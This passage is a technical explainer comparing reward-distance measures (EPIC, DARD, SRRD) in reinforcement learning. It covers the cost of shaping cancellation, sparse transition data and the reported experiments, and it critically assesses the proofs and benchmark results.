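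The last mean covers every combination of an x' with an x'', using the action u that led to x''. Each set has N_A × N_T states, so the amount of computation is proportional to N_V × N_A² × N_T². This mean varies between transitions, so the user can't drop it, as they can in EPIC.

Shaping still cancels exactly, because the last term reuses the next states from the other two averages. Write Φ̄' and Φ̄'' for the averages of Φ over these two sets of next states. The first three terms leave γ²Φ̄'' − γΦ̄', which the last term cancels for any number of samples. If the user drew new states for the last term, their averages would differ from Φ̄' and Φ̄'' and leave an error that varied between transitions, unless the model was deterministic and the set of actions fixed, so that it returned the same next states each time.

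Wulfe and colleagues mention that sampling could reduce the computation needed for the last average. One way to do this without losing exact invariance is to pair each x' with one randomly chosen x'', using every state once. Shaping then still contributes −γ²Φ̄'' + γΦ̄', and the average needs only N_A × N_T queries, but the last term is noisier.

### Action grids

Wulfe and colleagues used deterministic transition models in their experiments, so they needed only one next state per action. They took the actions from an evenly spaced grid. Bouncing Balls has two action dimensions with eight values each, for a total of 64 actions. Reacher has two with four values each, for a total of 16 actions, so the last average covers only 256 combinations.

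With 100,000 scored transitions, DARD's last average took about 410 million reward queries in Bouncing Balls and 26 million in Reacher. Both are below the 1.07 billion for EPIC at its usual sample size. DARD also required predictions of the next states, which in Reacher meant running the simulator in parallel on eight processor cores.

This advantage disappears quickly as the number of action dimensions grows. With k values in each of d dimensions, the grid contains k^d actions and the last average covers k^(2d) combinations. The table lists these counts for k = 8.

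| Action dimensions | Actions | Combinations per scored transition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 512 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 7 | 2.1 million | 4.4 trillion |

A robot arm with seven joints would therefore make this grid unusable. Using two values per joint would reduce the total to 16,384 combinations, but the grid would then omit everything between those values. Drawing actions at random avoids the problem, because the error of a random average falls with the number of draws at the same rate in any number of dimensions. Shaping still cancels as long as the last term reuses the next states.

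A coarse grid of actions also causes an error that confidence intervals can't show, because every repetition uses the same actions. If a 4 × 4 grid includes the limits of the action range, 12 of its 16 points lie on the boundary. DARD then compares each transition mostly with the results of extreme actions, even if the user scores more transitions.

### Which distance varies more between samples?

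Wulfe and colleagues tested how much each distance changes from one dataset to another. For each of several dataset sizes, they drew 100 datasets from a much larger pool, estimated the distance from the true reward on each, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the mean. They used random coverage in Reacher but expert coverage in Bouncing Balls, because small random samples there often contained no rewarded transitions, which left the distance undefined.

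They compared three kinds of reward:

| Reward | Narrower intervals |
|---|---|
| True reward plus random noise | About the same |
| Regression on ordinary recorded transitions | DARD |
| Regression on shuffled transitions | EPIC |

The noisy rewards came in three versions with increasing amounts of noise. More noise widened the intervals for both distances by similar amounts. The noise had the same size on possible and impossible transitions, so EPIC had no particular disadvantage.

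With the ordinary regression network, a few extreme values on impossible transitions can change EPIC's averages substantially, so the distance depends on which states the dataset contains. DARD queries few such transitions, and its distance varies less.

When the network is trained on shuffled transitions, EPIC can combine states from across the dataset and get reliable values for them. Wulfe and colleagues say this effectively makes the dataset larger. DARD draws its extra transitions only from nearby states, so it gains less.

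These intervals understate the uncertainty for someone with a single dataset, because the average of 100 independent estimates varies only a tenth as much as one estimate. The study measures only consistency between datasets, because nobody knows the correct distances for the learned rewards. Estimates can be very consistent and still be far from the distance the user wanted to measure.

### Errors that more samples don't remove

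Suppose R_A on the three-state line is the true reward and R_B is a learned one. R_B then wrongly gives the impossible jump a value of 4, and correcting this mistake would make the distance 0. The EPIC estimate averages 0.37 with batches of ten and converges to 0.40, which is further from 0, as the batch grows.

More samples bring the estimate closer to the exact distance between the two reward functions, but that distance still reflects any systematic errors in their values for impossible transitions.

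The same thing happened with a trained network in Bouncing Balls. EPIC's distance for the ordinary regression network was precise but misleading, at 0.690 with a standard error of only 0.002.

A user can partly separate sampling error from the effect of wrong reward values by repeating the estimate with a larger batch. If the distance changes a lot, the first batch was too small. If it stays the same, sampling error in the averages is probably small, but the distance may still reflect wrong reward values. To check for wrong values, the user can change D_S while keeping D fixed, or compare the network's outputs on impossible transitions with its outputs on recorded ones.

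DARD has the same limitation, although it queries fewer impossible transitions. On the three-state line, a computer can list all three actions and their next states, so the calculation needs no sampling. The DARD distance between R_A and R_B is still 0.33, because the last average includes the jump from 1 to 3.

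## What if rewards are known only on recorded transitions?

Sometimes one of the rewards is known only for the transitions in a dataset. For example, a hospital's records show which treatments a patient received and what happened next, so a reward based on outcomes has values only for those events. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reward distances for offline evaluation when a dataset contains the true rewards, but computing EPIC's averages also requires the true reward on unrecorded transitions.

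Nyanhongo and colleagues call this problem transition sparsity, meaning that the sample contains only a minority of the possible combinations of its states and actions. (A sparse reward is one that is zero on most transitions.) They attribute transition sparsity to too few rollouts (runs of a policy) and to restricted movement. For example, a 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time makes fewer than 400 different transitions. Collecting more rollouts fixes only the first cause.

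### The shaping that remains

Let N(s) be the set of next states recorded from s. The obvious substitute for EPIC's average reward for leaving s is the average over N(s), which gives

Ĉ(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ mean R(s', ·, N(s')) − mean R(s, ·, N(s))

plus a constant. Now shape R with a potential Φ, and write Φ̄(N) for the mean of Φ over a set N. Shaping adds

[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ̄(N(s')) − Φ(s')] − [γΦ̄(N(s)) − Φ(s)] = γ²Φ̄(N(s')) − γΦ̄(N(s))

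If every state had the same recorded successors, this remainder would be constant and would not affect the Pearson distance. In most recordings, different states have different successors, so the remainder varies from transition to transition.

The three-cell corridor, where R is 1 for entering cell 3 and the shaping gives cell 2 a potential of 2, shows the size of the effect. Let γ be 0.5 again, and suppose the dataset contains only the four possible moves.

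| Move | Ĉ(R) | Ĉ(R with shaping) | Remaining shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 2 → 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 → 2 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1 |

The distance between these equivalent rewards is 0.64. It was 0.82 with no correction, and 0 when EPIC could query all nine pairs of cells. The recording already contains every move the agent can make, so a longer one would not help.

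A user could instead keep the denominators of EPIC's query-based estimator and count each missing reward as 0. The correction is then too small, because if a fraction v of the rewards for leaving s is recorded, the average removes only that fraction of Φ(s). In the corridor this happens to work better, giving a distance of 0.30. On a 20 × 20 grid, though, the estimator would divide the sum of about four recorded rewards by 400, and nearly all the shaping would remain.

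Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate the second problem with eight states and one action. Every reward is 1 plus shaping from random potentials between −20 and 20, with γ = 0.5, so a correct canonical reward is always 0. They computed EPIC's estimate for one transition in 1,000 simulations. Its standard deviation was 0 with every transition available, 2.84 with about 33% missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. If the potentials were uniform over their range, the uncorrected reward would have a standard deviation of about 12.9, so more than half the spread due to shaping remained with 77% missing. DARD's estimates varied less because its averages need fewer states, but Nyanhongo and colleagues object that such local averages make DARD sensitive to which transitions each sample contains.

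### SRRD's eight terms

Their own distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), starts from averages over recorded successors and adds further averages to cancel the shaping that these leave behind. It uses six sets of states:

- S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₅ the states that follow S₁.
- S₂ contains the states that follow s, leaving out terminal states, and S₆ the states that follow S₂.
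- S₃ contains every state from which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ every state in which one ends.

The transformed reward is the sum of the terms in the table, where Φ₁ is the mean of Φ over S₁, and so on.

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s', A, S₁)] | γ²Φ₁ − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s, A, S₂)] | −γΦ₂ + Φ(s) |
| −γE[R(S₃, A, S₄)] | −γ²Φ₄ + γΦ₃ |
| γ²E[R(S₁, A, S₅)] | γ³Φ₅ − γ²Φ₁ |
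| −γE[R(S₂, A, S₆)] | −γ²Φ₆ + γΦ₂ |
| γE[R(S₃, A, S₆)] | γ²Φ₆ − γΦ₃ |
| −γ²E[R(S₄, A, S₅)] | −γ³Φ₅ + γ²Φ₄ |

The right-hand column sums to zero, so SRRD removes shaping completely if every reward in these averages is available. The first four terms alone would leave Φ₁, Φ₂, Φ₃ and Φ₄. Each of the last four terms cancels one of these but introduces the potential of the states where its transitions end. Nyanhongo and colleagues were free to choose those end states, and they used S₅ twice and S₆ twice so that the new potentials cancel too.

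The choice also makes some of the needed rewards likely to be known. Steps from S₁ to S₅ follow the recorded dynamics, and the last average, from S₄ to S₅, contains those steps because S₄ includes all of S₁. Similarly, the average from S₃ to S₆ is guaranteed to contain the steps from S₂ to S₆, because S₂ excludes terminal states and no recorded transition starts in one.

### What the proof establishes

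Theorem 1 in the SRRD paper bounds the "relative shaping error" for two equivalent rewards known on the same transitions. This error is the non-constant part of the remaining shaping divided by an upper limit on the size of the unshaped canonical reward. If M is the largest absolute potential and Z is the largest absolute unshaped reward, the error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD.

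This ranking depends on how many terms each transformation has. The proof uses the same worst-case remaining shaping, 2M, for all three methods and divides it by 2Z, 3Z and 6Z, because two, three and six terms are left when the hard-to-record transitions are missing. Extra terms therefore improve the bound even if they don't reduce the shaping. The actual canonical reward may also be much smaller than its upper limit, and Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the order may not hold in practice.

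The discount gives a better reason to expect SRRD to do well. The proof sets γ to 1 when it bounds the remaining shaping. If γ is kept, the same worst cases give (1 + γ)M for EPIC, γ(1 + γ)M for DARD and γ²(1 + γ)M for SRRD. With γ = 0.7, the value in the main sparsity experiment, these are 1.70M, 1.19M and 0.83M. With γ = 0.99, they are 1.99M, 1.97M and 1.95M, so the advantage almost disappears. SRRD may still gain from averaging the potential over states two steps away, which usually evens out more of the potential's variation.

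The theorem also assumes that almost no rewards are missing from SRRD's first six terms. This assumption fails when movement is restricted, because the averages cover every pair of starting and end states, and on a grid most pairs are more than one step apart. The table gives the counts for a 20 × 20 grid, away from the edges, with every possible move recorded.

| Average | Pairs of cells | Single steps |
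|---|---|---|
| EPIC, from s to every cell | 400 | 4 |
| DARD, from the neighbours of s to those of s' | 16 | 9 |
| SRRD, from S₁ to S₅ or from S₂ to S₆ | 36 | 16 |
| SRRD, from S₄ to S₅ or from S₃ to S₆ | 3,600 | 36 |

More than half the pairs from S₁ to S₅ are therefore missing, although the theorem treats that loss as negligible.

In the corridor, by contrast, the averages from S₁ to S₅ and from S₂ to S₆ are complete. The distances between R and its shaped copy are:

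| Method | Averaging recorded rewards only | Counting missing rewards as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| EPIC | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| DARD | 0 | 0 |
| SRRD | 0.64 | 0.17 |

DARD gets the right answer because its last average contains only moves that the agent can make. The agent can move from cell 1 to cell 2, and from cell 2 to cell 1 or 3, so the average for the move from 1 to 2 uses only the recorded steps from 2 to 1 and from 2 to 3. When SRRD averages over recorded rewards, its last four terms cancel and leave EPIC's estimate unchanged, so a smaller bound on the worst error doesn't make SRRD more accurate on every dataset.

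SRRD does avoid one of DARD's weaknesses. Each of its terms depends on s alone, on s' alone or on neither, whereas DARD's last term depends on both together. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution and there are no terminal states, SRRD's transformation is itself potential shaping, so it preserves the ranking of policies. Nyanhongo and colleagues use this to derive a regret limit twice as large as EPIC's:

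regret ≤ 32K‖R_A‖₂ D_SRRD(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ)

But the proof requires canonical rewards to have mean zero, which it ensures by giving S₁, S₂, S₄, S₅ and S₆ the same distribution. SRRD's formula then reduces to EPIC's. The proof does not establish this limit for sparse recordings, which are the reason for using SRRD.

### Recognising two versions of one reward

The first experiment used a 20 × 20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls on a grid of the same size. Nyanhongo and colleagues generated a reward and made a shaped copy, so the correct distance between the two was always 0. The shaping was one to five times as large as the reward. They sampled the reward and its copy with separate rollouts of a uniformly random policy and measured the distance on the transitions that both samples contained. They averaged the results over 200 trials at each sample size from 1 to 2,000 rollouts.

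| Condition | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of moves go to a random state | Rises with the number of rollouts | SRRD approaches 0 fastest, followed by DARD and then EPIC |
| Only moves to adjacent states | Below 10% at every sample size | SRRD is clearly closest to 0; EPIC is almost as far away as the uncorrected distance |

Coverage is the share of all combinations of state, action and next state that appear in the sample. The results are curves without exact values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. EPIC's failure in the second row is expected, given the denominator of 400.

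The order stayed the same when the researchers averaged only over recorded rewards. This was generally more accurate than counting missing rewards as 0, especially at low coverage, though it can also be less accurate, as in the corridor.

These tests compare only equivalent rewards, so a useless distance that returned 0 for every pair would have scored perfectly. In another test, Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise to the rewards. SRRD still did best with noise up to the size of the largest shaped reward. At five times that size, all the methods gave nearly the same distances as the uncorrected comparison. The researchers describe this as a loss of effectiveness, but a large distance may be correct, because noise that isn't potential shaping makes the rewards really different.

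A smaller experiment on a 15 × 15 grid gives exact figures, which are much less favourable. The reward came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning applied to an agent that mostly moves right and down. The researchers sampled two shaped versions of it with four policies. Coverage in this table is the share of feasible transitions only. Each cell gives the values for 50 and then 100 trajectories.

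| Sampling policy | Coverage | SRRD distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right and down | 56.9%, 74.6% | 0.57, 0.56 |
| Uniform | 33.2%, 43.4% | 0.62, 0.60 |
| Biased towards the top | 11.9%, 14.3% | 0.64, 0.63 |
| Biased towards the left | 10.9%, 13.0% | 0.62, 0.62 |

Two shaped versions of one reward should be at distance 0, but the SRRD distance was about 0.58 even with every feasible transition available. That distance means a correlation of only about 0.33, so SRRD left much of the shaping in place. EPIC and DARD did worse, at 0.63 to 0.70, which is close to the 0.71 between unrelated rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues use the SRRD distance of 0.58 as the benchmark and conclude that the uniform and diagonal policies come close to it.

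### Identifying agents from their rewards

The agent-identification test checks whether the distances can also be used to distinguish between rewards. DARD did slightly worse than EPIC on this test. The rewards were either specified by hand or inferred from behaviour by one of three inverse reinforcement learning methods. Each figure below is the average percentage accuracy over those four kinds of reward.

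| Domain | No correction | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Bouncing Balls | 49.4 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Drone combat | 70.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
| StarCraft II | 72.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge (an Atari game) | 67.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Robot manipulation | 81.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Hospital records | 56.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

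SRRD had the highest average accuracy in every domain. It was more accurate than EPIC in 26 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward, and more accurate than DARD in 25. Nyanhongo and colleagues found the advantage statistically significant in 22 of the comparisons with EPIC and 24 of those with DARD.

SRRD's average lead over EPIC was 5.5 points with hand-specified rewards and about 3 points with inferred ones. All five of the comparisons SRRD lost involved inferred rewards. EPIC scored higher on one kind in drone combat (77.7% to 76.7%) and one in the hospital records (61.4% to 60.9%), and DARD scored higher once each in Bouncing Balls, StarCraft II and Montezuma's Revenge, by about one point or less. In three domains, the researchers had added potential shaping to the hand-specified rewards, which favours a method built to remove it. Inferred rewards may also differ in ways that aren't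 potential shaping.

The hospital result is weaker than it looks. The task was to assign 409 patients to five diagnosis groups, and 187 were in the same group, so always guessing that group would be right about 46% of the time. The significance test also treats the 200 repetitions as independent even though they reused the same patients, so it probably overstates the certainty.

Two agents can also be easy to tell apart even if their rewards would lead to equally good results, so high accuracy here doesn't show that SRRD predicts policy performance.

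### How much a recording can reveal

A recording may also contain too little information for any method. If it is a single trajectory that never revisits a state, each state has one recorded successor, and the average reward for leaving a state is the reward for that one step. With averages over recorded rewards, the transformed rewards in EPIC and SRRD are both γ times the next step's reward, plus a constant. DARD's transformed reward is 0 everywhere, so its distance is undefined.

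A better average couldn't solve this. For any two lists of rewards on such a trajectory, we can pick a potential for the first state and work forward, choosing each next potential so that shaping accounts exactly for the difference at that step. Any two lists therefore differ only by shaping on the recorded transitions, so a distance that ignored all shaping would have to be 0 for every pair.

Only states that recur give the data any power to separate shaping from real differences. In the corridor, four rewards and three unknown potentials leave one quantity that shaping can't change:

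[R(2 → 3) + γR(3 → 2)] − [R(2 → 1) + γR(1 → 2)]

This compares going right and back with going left and back. It is 1 for both R and its shaped copy, so the two rewards agree on the agent's only decision.

Exact repeats are rare in continuous data, so Nyanhongo and colleagues convert the observations into discrete states, and in StarCraft II they also cluster similar ones. The distance then depends on the grouping. Broader groups provide more successors for each average, but shaping no longer cancels exactly if the potential varies within a group.

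### Filling the gaps or avoiding them

A model fitted to the recorded rewards can also fill in the missing ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues tried this in Bouncing Balls with linear regression, decision trees and neural networks, and linear regression was the most accurate. Using its predictions generally improved all three distances when rewards were polynomials of the state and action features. When rewards were sinusoidal or random, the versions without predictions tended to do better. A fitted model brings back the problem of out-of-distribution values, because most of the missing rewards are for impossible transitions, which are absent from its training data. SRRD remained the most accurate of the three distances with predicted rewards, probably because it relies on them less.

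NPEC, the baseline that searches for the potential directly, needs rewards only on the transitions it compares. In the corridor, it could find the exact potential and return a distance of 0. On a trajectory without repeated states, it would also return 0 for unrelated rewards, unless the user restricted the potential, for example by requiring it to be smooth.

Comparing whole trajectories avoids the problem of missing transitions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which evaluates a reward by the preferences it implies between distributions of trajectories. Shaping can't change the preference between two distributions of infinite trajectories that share their starting states.

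But recorded trajectories end, so the return still includes γᵀ times the potential of the final state. After 200 steps with γ = 0.99, that factor is still 0.13, so a large potential could reverse the preference between two trajectories with similar returns. Comparing trajectories also loses detail about individual steps. Two rewards can rank every recorded trajectory identically and still disagree about a choice that none of those trajectories contains.
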